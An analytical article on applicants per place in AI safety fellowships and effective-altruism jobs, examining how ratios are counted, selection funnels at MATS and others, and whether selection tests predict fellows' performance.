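# Applicants per position in AI safety jobs and training fellowships

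## What an applicant ratio counts

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Organisations that hire or train people for this work often publish how many applied for each opening, commonly from about ten to more than fifty. People thinking of entering the field read these figures as their odds of being accepted. Others cite them when arguing over whether the field is short of talent, money or experienced researchers to supervise newcomers. Both uses depend on what the organisation counted.

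### The openings

The simplest case is a permanent job, which an employer usually advertises for one person or a handful. Much of the published data instead concerns fellowships, which are fixed-term training or research placements, usually mentored and often paid. A fellowship may lead to a job but does not include one. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told applicants for its mid-2026 fellowships that it did not guarantee anyone a full-time offer.

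MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) runs a 12-week, full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London that trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors. It pays fellows $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, plus housing and travel, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

The Anthropic Fellows programme lasts four months. Anthropic provides mentors and about $15,000 a month for computing, and fellows work on an empirical project meant to produce public output, such as a paper. The stipend is $4,615 a week, according to a careers site's copy of Anthropic's posting for the economics and policy part of the January 2027 cohort. Safety is now only one part of the programme. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from a university careers office, lists five tracks, including reinforcement learning and systems performance, so an application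 total for the whole programme would include many people who did not apply for safety work.

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a four- to five-week machine-learning bootcamp in London that prepares people for technical safety work. It planned about 30 places for its October and November 2026 round, with travel, housing and food covered but no stipend. Some alumni go on to MATS, so the same person can be counted as an applicant to ARENA one season and to MATS the next.

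### The ratio and its inverse

The applicant ratio is the number of applications divided by the number of places offered or filled. The acceptance rate is its inverse, written as a percentage. To convert one into the other, divide it into 100:

applicants per place = 100 ÷ acceptance rate in per cent

An acceptance rate of 4% therefore means 25 applicants per place, and 50 applicants per place means an acceptance rate of 2%.

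Dividing 1 by the acceptance rate gives the number of applicants per place, but rounding affects the result more when the rate is low. A programme that reports "about 10%" has roughly ten applicants per place whichever way it rounded. If it reports "about 1%", the true rate might be 1.5% or 0.5%, which would mean 67 or 200 applicants per place.

Averaging acceptance rates across programmes can also mislead. Suppose two programmes have the same number of places, and one has 10 applicants per place and the other has 50. Together they have 30 applicants per place, an acceptance rate of 3.3%. Averaging their separate rates of 10% and 2% gives 6%, or about 17 applicants per place, which would be right only if the two programmes had received the same number of applications.

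The ratio also depends on whether it counts positions offered or positions filled. An employer who advertises one post, attracts 80 applicants and hires nobody has 80 applicants per post advertised, but the ratio per post filled is undefined. This can happen because most organisations have a hiring bar, a minimum quality below which they would rather leave the place empty. In what follows, a qualified applicant is someone above that bar, whether or not there was a place for them.

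### One cohort, several ratios

A selection funnel is the series of stages in an application process, with the number of people left after each. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives an unusually detailed funnel for the summer 2026 cohort. It starts with 2,203 people and ends with the 126 who received an offer.

In stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, which are broad research areas. A large language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, and 1,991 people got through. In stage 2, language models scored their materials against set criteria. On the empirical track, by far the largest, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. This stage removed the most people. The 804 who reached stage 3 applied to particular streams, each a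 research agenda led by one or more mentors. The streams invited 519 people to an interview or a work test and put 189 on their ranked lists. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

The third column below shows the number of people at each point divided by the 126 offers. The last column divides by the 108 people who accepted an offer, a figure from MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*.

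| Starting point of the count | People | Per offer | Per accepted offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Passed stage 1 | 1,991 | 15.8 | 18.4 |
| Reached stage 3 | 804 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Had an interview or work-test invitation | 519 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Made a stream's ranked list | 189 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Every row describes the same summer and the same places. An organisation that counts everyone who submits a form would report 17.5 applicants per place. One that counts only the candidates its senior staff look at might report about six for an identical process. A reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the first was nearly three times as hard to get into.

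The top row also includes people who had not yet spent much time applying. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a successful applicant's account of the following round, puts the initial form at about two hours, out of 35 to 40 for the whole process. The bottom row comes closest to a count of qualified applicants. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes people with an offer or a waiting-list place as having passed the mentors' bar. By that definition, there were 1.5 qualified applicants per offer. The true figure could be higher, since a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank twenty applicants.

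Offers and places differ because people turn offers down for another fellowship, a job or a degree course. Of the 126 offers MATS made, 18 had no matching acceptance. Someone deciding whether to apply needs the chance of an offer, which was 5.7%. Someone who wants to know how many people the programme trains needs the number of places filled, which amounted to 4.9% of applicants. The ratio could also use the cohort of 120 that MATS had announced, which gives 18.4 applicants per planned place.

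The figures by track count each applicant under every track they chose, about 1.6 on average. Added up, the five tracks show 3,465 applicants and 186 offers, though only 2,203 people applied and 126 got offers. Compute Infrastructure has the highest ratio, with 277 applicants and 6 offers, or 46 applicants per offer, compared with 16 on the empirical track. This ratio does not measure competition for a set of Compute Infrastructure places, because the six people who chose that track and got offers could have received them from any stream, quite possibly an empirical one.

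### How firm the MATS figures are

All this comes from an unsigned analysis on a public site separate from MATS's main website. The overview page, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026, before the cohort started in June, so the 108 acceptances don't account for any later withdrawals or promotions from the waiting list.

The number of applicants who reached stage 3 is uncertain. It is about 600 in the overview, 804 in the funnel table, 1,059 on the page on stream matching, and 1,064 in the summary in MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*. Depending on the count used, there were between 4.8 and 8.4 stage 3 applicants per offer.

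Some of the gap may arise because the "about 600" covers only the empirical track. It appears in the description of the empirical score, and the funnel table lists 638 empirical applicants at stage 3. Some may also come from applicants who advanced by other routes. MATS let 14 people through because of their coding test results and added another 133 whom the language model had recommended for particular streams. Neither explanation comes close to 1,059. The commentary beneath the funnel table is also unreliable in places. According to it, Compute Infrastructure applicants had better pass rates than empirical ones at most stages, but in the table their rates are worse at every stage.

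The counts at the two ends of the funnel are much more reliable. The overview's "about 120" offers is a plausible rounding of 126. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 2,210 completed applications, while the funnel has 2,203 people because seven of them had two entries each. Either number gives 17.5 per offer, so the headline ratio is reasonably safe. The stage 3 ratio is best treated as roughly six.

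Repeat applicants across cohorts matter much more than seven duplicates within a cohort. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, said they had applied to MATS before. The five most recent cohorts up to that summer received 7,022 completed applications, a total that counts some people two or three times. MATS encourages people to reapply, and those who applied in an earlier 2026 round can start from a pre-filled form.

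### One person, several applications

The same double counting happens across programmes within a single season, where it can distort the ratio far more. Suppose 3,000 people each apply to the same five fellowship programmes, which offer 60 places each. Each programme accurately reports 50 applicants per place, but the 3,000 people are competing for 300 places in total, which is ten people per place.

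The general rule is:

people per place = applicants per place ÷ applications per person

Here that is 50 ÷ 5 = 10. The applicants per place must be total applications divided by total places, across every programme whose places count.

The effect on one person's odds depends on how similarly the programmes rank applicants. If each of the five picked its 60 fellows by an independent lottery, an applicant would have a 2% chance at each and a 9.6% chance of at least one offer. About 288 people would get first-round offers, a few of them more than one. If all five instead ranked the applicants identically, they would send their first offers to the same 60 people. Each person could accept only one, so 240 places would stay empty until the programmes made further offers. In both cases, all 300 places would eventually fill if enough applicants qualified, and every programme would still report 50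 applicants per place.

Some applicants do apply to many programmes. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is a first-person account by someone who set out to leave a job in South Africa for technical safety research and applied to "every fellowship that was open". A footnote lists seven (Astra, CAIRF, ERA, MARS, MATS, Pivotal and SPAR). Several rejected the applicant before MATS accepted them in mid-November. Seven programmes could therefore each count an applicant, though only one person applied and took one place. The writer also complains that fellowships cluster their deadlines on the same weekends, which would matter little if the programmes drew on separate pools of people.

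One person can also be counted more than once within a single programme. MATS doesn't limit how many streams a person may apply to. The applicant who described the autumn 2026 round answered 14 questions to apply to nine streams, and was accepted by one and rejected by eight. Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship had already rejected the same person. MATS's overall total includes this applicant once, but if each stream published its own ratio, the applicant would be included in nine of them.

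Two people who wrote up their experience online are probably not typical and may have applied more widely than most. Correcting a published ratio requires knowing the average number of applications per person across the whole pool, which a programme cannot work out from its own forms unless it asks applicants where else they applied.

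## The reported numbers for fellowships and jobs

Most of the published ratios come from the programmes and employers themselves. ARENA publishes its numbers in an impact report after each round. *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) gives figures for the summer fellowship of the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, states its acceptance rate when it invites applications. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and Rethink Priorities have shared their figures as employers on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism. This movement looks for the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI risk among its priorities.

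The remaining numbers come from applicants. *On failing to get EA jobs*, a 2024 post under the pseudonym Ávila, repeats a remark attributed to CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, about its internship. The blogger yeedrag described a season of applications in 2025, including a successful one to SPAR, an unpaid online research programme.

In the table, the ratio is applications per place offered unless the sixth column gives another basis. The ratios for MATS, SPAR and Pivotal come from acceptance rates.

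| Organisation | Date | Applications | Places | Ratio | Basis of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fellowships and training** | | | | | | |
| MATS | Summer 2022 | – | – | 3 | 33% acceptance rate | MATS |
| ERA | Summer 2023 | 631 | 31 | 20 | Applications, for all existential risks | OscarD |
| CHAI internship | By 2024 | 600 | 20 | 30 | Second-hand, round numbers | Ávila |
| ARENA 4.0 | July 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 11 | Applications per person selected | ARENA |
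| ARENA 5.0 | Early 2025 | about 350 | 33 | 11 | Applications per person selected | ARENA |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | – | – | 23 | 4.3% of first-stage applicants | MATS |
| ARENA 6.0 | June 2025 | about 280 | 31 | 9 | Applications per person selected | ARENA |
| SPAR | Autumn 2025 | – | – | 6 | About 18%, from a participant | yeedrag |
| Pivotal | 2026 | – | about 25 | 29–33 | Its own estimates, 3% and 3.5% | Pivotal |
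| **Effective altruism jobs, not specifically AI safety** | | | | | | |
| CEA, copyeditor | 2019 | 183 | 1 | 183 | Applicants per hire | CEA |
| CEA, 12 roles | January 2021 to April 2022 | 54 per role | – | 54 | Applications per position advertised | CEA |
| Rethink Priorities | From 2020 | – | – | 60 or more | Per offer, non-management roles | Rethink Priorities |

### Fellowships

Apart from MATS's first open round, ARENA and SPAR have the lowest ratios among the training programmes. ARENA's is low partly because it advertises in "relatively narrow channels", such as established AI safety Slack groups, its own mailing list and the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, to reach people who already know something about the field. Advertising more widely could easily double a programme's ratio without making it any harder for a good candidate to get in. SPAR's ratio is low because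 its intake is large. It is remote and pays no stipend, so it could accept about 300 people in one batch in 2025. The 18% is an average across projects, and yeedrag warns that the odds vary greatly between them.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 EA Forum post, ranks programmes by how ready an applicant should be. It puts ARENA, SPAR, ERA and Pivotal one level below MATS and CHAI. A commenter thought it "wild" to group SPAR with ERA, and suggested separating part-time unpaid programmes from full-time paid ones. The ratios support separating SPAR from ERA, but they do not follow the rest of the ranking, since Pivotal accepts a smaller share of its applicants than MATS, which is a level higher.

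MATS's 4.3% acceptance rate for summer 2025 counts everyone who entered the first stage. Among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%, or 14 applicants per place instead of 23. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement among the rates that applicants tell each other. For MATS, yeedrag gives a range of 5% to 8%, where 8% is the rumoured rate for the round yeedrag entered. People who pass on such rumours seldom specify which applicants are counted.

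ERA's 631 applications came from 556 people, because some applied in several subject areas, so there were 18 applicants for each of the 31 places. ERA had planned about 20 places but added more because it thought the applications were so strong. Some of the extra places went to remote fellows, whom it had no room to host. With the 20 places originally planned, there would have been about 32 applications per place. Fewer than half of the applications, 294, were for AI governance or technical AI safety. The others were for subjects such as climate, biosecurity and nuclear risk. ERA divided the places between subjects according to the quality of the applications, so its AI places may have had more or fewer than 20 applications each.

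ERA's later round may have been much more competitive. As yeedrag recalls, about 20% of applicants reached the second stage, 3% reached the final stage, and 1% got an offer. That would mean 100 applicants per place, five times the 2023 ratio. This figure is not in the table because yeedrag only believes the rates were "something like" these.

Pivotal's two figures are also estimates. Pivotal predicted the rate in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* while the round was still open to applications. Its later call for the cohort starting in June 2026 gives a usual rate of around 3%, and a range of 1% to 5% for similar programmes, which is 20 to 100 applicants per place. ARENA and SPAR both fall outside that range.

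### Jobs

The argument about how hard these jobs are to get goes back at least to 2019, when a pseudonymous applicant published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The writer had applied for 20 effective altruism positions in 12 months, in areas such as movement-building, grantmaking and work on the long-term future, and received no offers.

The post caused alarm, but its result was unsurprising if ratios then were similar to those CEA later reported. With 54 applicants per job, a person with average odds who makes 20 independent applications has a 69% chance of getting no offers. The calculation is crude, since nobody's odds are exactly average and rejections by different employers are correlated. Still, a year without an offer doesn't show that the applicant was unsuitable.

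Large employers in the movement were hiring very few people at the time. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety work, opened a recruitment round for research analysts in February 2018 and made it one of its top priorities for the year. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that it hired five people. These were generalist posts, and the number of applicants per position can't be calculated from the number of hires alone.

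CEA's later data are more useful because they cover several rounds. CEA was actively trying to fill seven of the 12 roles, and the other five were "expressions of interest", standing forms for jobs it might fill one day. The two groups attracted almost the same number of applications per role, 54 and 53. CEA hired seven people, all for actively recruited roles, and one of those seven rounds ended with no hire.

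CEA first reported that it hired 2.4% of applicants to the active roles, or one in 42, but that omitted the round in which it hired nobody. After a commenter pointed this out, CEA agreed that about 1.9%, or one in 54, was more useful. Including the expressions of interest would raise the ratio to about 92 applicants per hire, but they probably don't belong in the calculation, since CEA treated at least some of them as a waiting list. When it opened a full round for a product manager, it asked the people who had filled in the form whether they were still interested.

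The copyeditor job shows how much one advertisement can change the number of applicants per position. The CEA employee who ran that round thought the advertisement had gone out too widely and asked for too little experience. The employee also referred several strong applicants to jobs elsewhere, and suggested that 3 successes among the 183 applicants might be a fairer count than 1, which would make 61 applicants per success.

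Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on several causes, regularly received more than 60 applications per offer for non-management roles. Management roles drew far fewer. Its most competitive round was for an operations associate.

None of the job figures comes from a dedicated AI safety employer such as Apollo Research, METR or the UK AI Security Institute. Those organisations hire for more specialised technical work, and some pay much more than a charity does, so their ratios could differ from CEA's in either direction. The fellowship figures can't be used instead, because a training programme looks for different applicants than an employer that needs a fully trained researcher.

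### Compared with ordinary hiring

CEA compared its early 2021 hiring round for a product manager with data from Ashby, a recruiting software company. The round attracted 52 applicants, of whom 28 had a screening interview, 7 reached a later interview, 2 did a work trial and 1 got the job. Ashby's customers hired about 4% of applicants for product manager jobs, or about 1 in 25, compared with CEA's 2%, or 1 in 52.

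CEA concluded that it might be slightly more selective than these companies. The commenter who had corrected the hiring rate thought the difference was much bigger, because Ashby's customers made offers to about 8% or 9% of applicants and roughly half declined, while CEA made one offer and the candidate accepted. The companies had about 12 applicants per offer, compared with 52 at CEA. The commenter added that the companies in Ashby's sample were high-growth technology companies, which were probably harder to get into than most employers.

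CEA replied that the size of an applicant pool depends heavily on where a job is advertised. Another product manager opening it had recently posted appeared on some job boards outside effective altruism and attracted 113 applicants, though CEA's hiring standard had hardly changed. CEA preferred to compare hiring rates among people who had reached the later interviews, which were 1 in 7 at CEA and 1 in 5 at the companies.

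The commenter's argument is stronger. Job applicants care about their chance of an offer, and even among people who reached the later interviews, the companies made offers to about 2 in 5. But CEA's rate comes from a single round with one hire, and it would have doubled if CEA had appointed both finalists. The evidence supports the claim that CEA was harder to get into than these companies, but doesn't show how much harder.

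The fellowship ratios look less exceptional against the same benchmark. ERA's 20 applications per place, MATS's 23 and Pivotal's roughly 30 are all close to the 25 applicants per hire at Ashby's customers. A fellowship with a 4% acceptance rate had about as many applicants per place as a product manager opening at a fast-growing technology company. However, Ashby's figures date from March 2022, and hiring has changed a good deal since then, so they are a weak guide to whether a 2026 ratio is unusual.

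### Whether competition has risen

At MATS, the number of applicants per place rose from 3 in 2022 to 23 in 2025. The 2022 figure was unusual, since that summer's programme was the first with open applications and presumably few people outside the field had heard of it. Competition among mentors also increased, with MATS accepting every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but 27% of those who applied for winter 2026, or nearly four applicants per mentor place.

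A reader of Pivotal's post had the impression that fellowships were getting more competitive every year. Pivotal replied with a "rough guess" that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed largely constant for about two years, because the number of places had grown along with interest. Pivotal's own places increased from 15 in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

This is consistent with the MATS figures, because most of their rise could have happened before Pivotal's two years began. For the later period, the best evidence comes from ARENA, which counted applications and selections in the same way for three rounds. Its ratio of applications to selections was 10.6 in both July 2024 and early 2025, and 9.0 in June 2025. The number of people applying also fell, from about 350 to about 280. MATS's offer rate rose from 4.3% in summer 2025 to 5.7% in summer 2026, although MATS may have defined a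 first-stage applicant differently in the two years. The only sign of a steep recent rise in applicants per position is yeedrag's recollection about ERA.

Pivotal's explanation is plausible because many programmes don't fix their number of places in advance. After seeing its applications, ERA took 11 more fellows than planned. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027 but will decide the number after seeing the applicants, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. When a programme adds places because of a strong year for applications, its ratio of applicants to places rises less than interest does.

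A fellowship can seem much harder to get into even when its acceptance rate stays the same, if people judge by how many rejected applicants they know. If Pivotal had accepted exactly 3% of applicants in both 2024 and 2025, its 15 places in 2024 would have meant 500 applicants and 485 rejections. Its 38 places in 2025 would have meant about 1,270 applicants and 1,230 rejections.

Getting in may also have become harder in a way that the ratio doesn't show. Pivotal thought that its best applicants had become more exceptional, while the standard for the last person admitted had stayed about the same. Rethink Priorities saw no real trend in applications per role from 2020 onwards, but had the impression that more of the people applying for research and operations jobs were highly qualified. Both accounts of applicant quality are impressions rather than measurements. If other applicants improve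 and the acceptance rate stays the same, someone whose abilities haven't changed is less likely to get in.

### Who publishes, and what they leave out

Several prominent fellowships don't appear to publish applicant numbers. Anthropic announced 10 to 15 places for its pilot in early 2025 and has since reported more than 200 fellows, but it gives no number of applications with either figure. According to the 2026 call for the *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month programme at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, 80% of its first cohort went on to full-time AI safety jobs. LASR Labs, which has teams write a research paper over 13 weeks in London, reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Neither gives an acceptance rate. IAPS and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also don't appear to publish applicant numbers for their fellowships (GovAI's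 is described in *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*).

Ávila heard that "only 3% of applicants made it this far" at IAPS, and that a GovAI representative had said it was so competitive that applying was probably not worth it. Neither remark is enough to calculate applicants per position, because the first refers to an unnamed stage of the process and the second contains no number.

A programme that wants good people to apply has reason to advertise its job placement rate and not mention how many applicants it rejects. Pivotal does publish its acceptance rate, but immediately tells readers that the rate "shouldn't do most of the work in your decision", and it offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it accepts. An organisation reporting to funders has the opposite incentive, because a low acceptance rate looks like evidence of quality. Even a careful employer can describe its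 own figures favourably. CEA's summary originally called its applicants' chance of an offer similar to industry averages, and CEA removed the sentence after the commenter challenged it.

Missing rounds can also bias the record. CEA's system had data on 34 roles, but CEA's analysis left out about two-thirds of them, including ten that were still recruiting. Hard-to-fill jobs stay open longer, so they are more likely to be missing from a snapshot like this, and their applicants have the least success.

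Applicants' accounts overrepresent rejections, because someone who gets the first job they apply for has little reason to write a post about it. Ávila wrote after 18 rejections and no acceptances. An update in June 2024 added about nine more rejections and three acceptances, for an overall success rate of roughly one in ten.

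## What the ratios show about applicants and selection

### How many applicants are qualified

A high applicant ratio could mean many strong candidates, or a few strong ones among hundreds of weak ones. People argued for both readings on the EA Forum in July 2025, in the comments on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (Ball, 2025). Ball, a rejected applicant, described applying since January for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism. Each attracted hundreds of candidates, usually 300 to 400, and one at Open Philanthropy attracted more than 1,200.

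A commenter replied that over 800 of those 1,200 were "complete nonsense/very low effort applications", partly because some websites fill in forms automatically. The commenter was guessing, since Ball hadn't yet named the employer. Ball answered that there were still plenty of good people left after setting aside the "slush pile". If two-thirds of 350 applications for one job were worthless, about 117 serious ones would remain.

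Some employers get fewer applicants. In the same thread, a staff member at 80,000 Hours said that five hiring rounds there had attracted between 91 and 137 applicants each. The complaint came up again in a February 2026 forum post. *80,000 Hours says we need more people* described hundreds of applicants with "top, even elite credentials" for every new role. Applicants can't see each other's applications, and this writer was relying on conversations and other people's posts.

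Hopeless applications are probably less common when the form takes longer to fill in. At MATS, where the first form takes about two hours, only about 10% of the summer 2026 applicants failed the screen for a minimum standard. Most of the others were still a long way from an offer. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* divides rejected people into near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong track, and long shots, but doesn't estimate how many belong in each group. The clearest near misses at MATS were the 63 people on its waiting list, who made up about 3% of those without an offer.

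### Why places stay empty despite high ratios

Some programmes with very high ratios don't fill all their places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reviews what organisations had published about hiring. Żurek reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, or more than 33 applicants for each person accepted, and that many admit fewer people than they have room for. She found the same at a few of the 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships she identified. Operations and field-building jobs also seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations, though her evidence for this is anecdotal.

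The fellowship findings come from Żurek's own research. She said in spring 2026 that it would be published soon, but it doesn't appear to be public as of early December 2026, so readers can't yet tell which fellowships had empty places or how many.

Her claim is plausible, because a programme with 33 applicants per place can fill every place only if at least 3% of them are qualified. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 30 places and 20 of them are qualified. The programme has 33 applicants per place but leaves 10 places empty. If it advertises more widely and attracts another 1,000 people, none of them qualified, the ratio doubles to 67 and the same 10 places stay empty. Overlap between programmes makes the shortage worse, because two programmes of this size that depend on the same 20 people can fill only 20 of their 60 places.

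Many openings also set requirements that have little to do with general ability. Żurek notes that governance work often requires living in Washington or Brussels, and that some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. A fellowship place is usually with a particular mentor, so a programme can have a waiting list while one of its mentors has found nobody suitable.

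The best numbers on failed searches come from outside AI safety. A staff member at Animal Advocacy Careers, a careers charity for people who want to help animals, told Ball that the charity had advertised about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers had to repost 18% of the roughly 380 jobs it considered high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the others. The comparison is partly circular, because the charity considered skill scarcity when deciding which jobs were high-impact. Still, most searches apparently didn't need a second advertisement, even for the jobs that were hardest to fill.

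Employers could fill more places by lowering the bar, but many believe they would lose a lot by doing so. One commenter cited a survey of effective altruism leaders, who valued their first choice for a junior job at a median of $50,000 more than their second choice. For senior jobs the gap was $225,000. Ball objected that only seven people had answered. Another commenter doubted that employers can identify their best candidate so reliably, and suggested that running the same hiring process five times might produce three or four different winners.

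### Whether a falling acceptance rate means better entrants

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion of his *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, thought it "very very obvious" that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. Kidd pointed to the falling acceptance rate and to rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores.

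Kidd and Habryka were judging participants by different standards, so participants could have improved by Kidd's and declined by Habryka's. Kidd's evidence was mostly about how well someone can carry out a technical research project. He said that more and more mentors wanted this above all, and he saw that as a good thing. Habryka wanted people who understand why AI might threaten humanity's survival and can think about what to do about it. He said half of recent participants couldn't explain the risk by the end of the programme, though he acknowledged that they might be better machine-learning researchers.

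Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had fallen slightly. This person remembered more impressive people in the earlier cohort, but also more "very incompetent" ones. To this attendee, Habryka's claim about half the participants seemed "somewhat true", although most people in the later cohort were very concerned about the risk.

Habryka also argued that a falling acceptance rate is not evidence of improvement. He cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. As a fellowship becomes more prestigious, it attracts more people who want it for their careers and who prepare for whatever the selection process rewards. The acceptance rate then falls, and more of the top scores go to people who are good at getting in. Another commenter's simpler explanation was that the early cohorts drew on people who had been interested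 in AI safety for years, most of whom had already applied.

A standard formula shows how much difference these effects could make. If selection scores are roughly normally distributed, then:

average advantage of those admitted = validity × selection intensity

The advantage is how many standard deviations better the admitted people are than the average applicant. Validity is the correlation between the selection score and real quality. Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the average admitted person's score is above the average for all applicants. It is about 1.09 when a programme admits 33% of applicants, as MATS did in 2022, and 2.12 when it admits 4.3%, as MATS did in 2025.

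With an assumed validity of 0.3, those admitted would be 0.33 standard deviations above the average applicant in the first case and 0.64 in the second. This gain of about 0.3 is modest for a ratio that rose more than sevenfold. It would disappear if the average applicant became 0.3 standard deviations worse, or if people preparing for the test halved its validity to 0.15, which would reduce the advantage in the second case to 0.32. Entrants could therefore get better, get worse or stay the same as the ratio rises.

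Mentors' ratings are more direct evidence, and they have barely changed. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings out of ten of 7.20 for summer 2024, 7.34 for the following winter, 7.16 for summer 2025 and 7.52 for winter 2026. Kidd wrote before the last of these cohorts. The first three show neither the steady rise he described nor the decline Habryka described, although Kidd may also have had earlier cohorts in mind.

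However, these averages combine the two standards in dispute. Mentors rate domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that one general factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation, so a mentor who thought highly of a fellow's research usually rated the fellow well on everything else. A second factor explained another 21% to 23%, which means a fellow could still do better on one standard than on the other. Testing Habryka's claim properly would require asking each cohort the same questions about AI risk.

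### How well selection predicts performance

MATS has also compared what it knew about applicants with how mentors later rated the ones it admitted. In the three cohorts it could test, applicants took a programming test from the company CodeSignal. The table combines results from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*

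| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentor ratings (correlation) | All application features and mentor ratings (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 0.34 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.26 |

AUC, or "area under the curve", is here the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher on the test than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A useless test would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one would have 1. The coding test had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, so it predicted fairly well who got in, partly because the scores were used in selection.

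The same circularity affects the overall score that MATS used in summer 2026. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the score's AUC for predicting which empirical applicants a stream would rank was 0.82 across the whole pool but 0.68 among those who reached stage 3. Most of the difference arose because MATS had used the score to decide who reached stage 3.

The coding test did not predict mentors' ratings. The correlations between test scores and ratings were all close to zero or slightly negative, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each is based on only 57 to 71 fellows, so the margin of error is about ±0.25.

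Mentors rate only the people who get in, so the test could still be useful for the whole pool despite these results. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. Admitted applicants mostly have good scores, and we can't learn much from the small differences between them about what would happen if MATS admitted people who can barely program. Suppose the correlation between coding scores and performance is 0.4 across all applicants. If the admitted group's scores are only half as spread out, the correlation within that group falls to about 0.21. With 60 people, a true correlation of 0.21 could easily come out close to zero.

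Selection on several qualities at once can lower the correlation further, or even make it negative. An applicant with a mediocre coding score probably needed an excellent research record to get in, while one with a brilliant score could get in with a weaker record. Among those admitted, the better programmers would tend to be the weaker researchers, even if the two abilities go together in the whole pool. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores also got slightly lower ratings for commitment to the mission. Selection alone could produce that pattern, though Habryka might read it as support for his view.

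A test designed outside MATS gave a similar result. In summer 2026, a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI set a five-hour research-engineering test, which 87 applicants completed. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found that their results had a correlation of 0.05 with MATS's overall score and 0.15 with the coding test, and chance could account for both. MATS noted that all 87 had already passed several stages, so the correlations across the whole pool would probably be higher.

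The last column of the table covers all the application features MATS could include, such as education and coding scores. R² is the share of the variation in mentors' ratings that these features account for, so 0.34 means 34%. MATS summarised the results as under 25%, but two of the three values are above that. The values may also overstate how well the features predict ratings, because the model for the two later cohorts had at least seven features and only 55 to 67 fellows. Seven irrelevant features would produce an R² of 0.11 to 0.13 by chance. According to MATS, the most consistent predictor was reviewers' judgement of an applicant's publication record.

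MATS recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The evidence supports dropping it as a way to rank strong applicants, but the test may still be useful for screening out very weak programmers. MATS could check this only by admitting some people with low scores. MATS concluded that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that precise ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Many applicants who narrowly miss a place would probably do about as well as those who narrowly get one.

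### Whether it is worth applying

Pivotal worried that good candidates were giving up when they saw its acceptance rate. It therefore published a simple model for deciding whether to apply, which *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* explains. The model works out to:

expected value = P × (F + I − A) + L − C

P is the applicant's own chance of getting in. F is the financial value of the fellowship, and I is what the applicant thinks the experience, contacts and contribution to AI safety are worth. A is the value of what they would otherwise do during the fellowship. L is the value of what they learn by applying, which Pivotal sets at £10, and C is the cost of the time the application takes.

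One of Pivotal's examples is an undergraduate with a 2% chance of getting in. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in money and £8,000 in other benefits, and the student would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work. Applying takes four hours, which at £20 an hour is £80 of the student's time.

0.02 × (£7,500 + £8,000 − £3,000) + £10 − £80 = £180

Applying is worthwhile for this student if their chance of success is above 0.56%, or about 1 in 180. The result depends heavily on the £8,000, which is the hardest number to estimate. Without it, the expected value is only £20.

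The time an application takes also matters. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, reported spending 22 hours on an application to MATS, including 13 on forms for particular streams. If Pivotal's application took that long, the undergraduate would lose £180 on average by applying. MATS pays considerably more than Pivotal, so a long application there can still be worthwhile.

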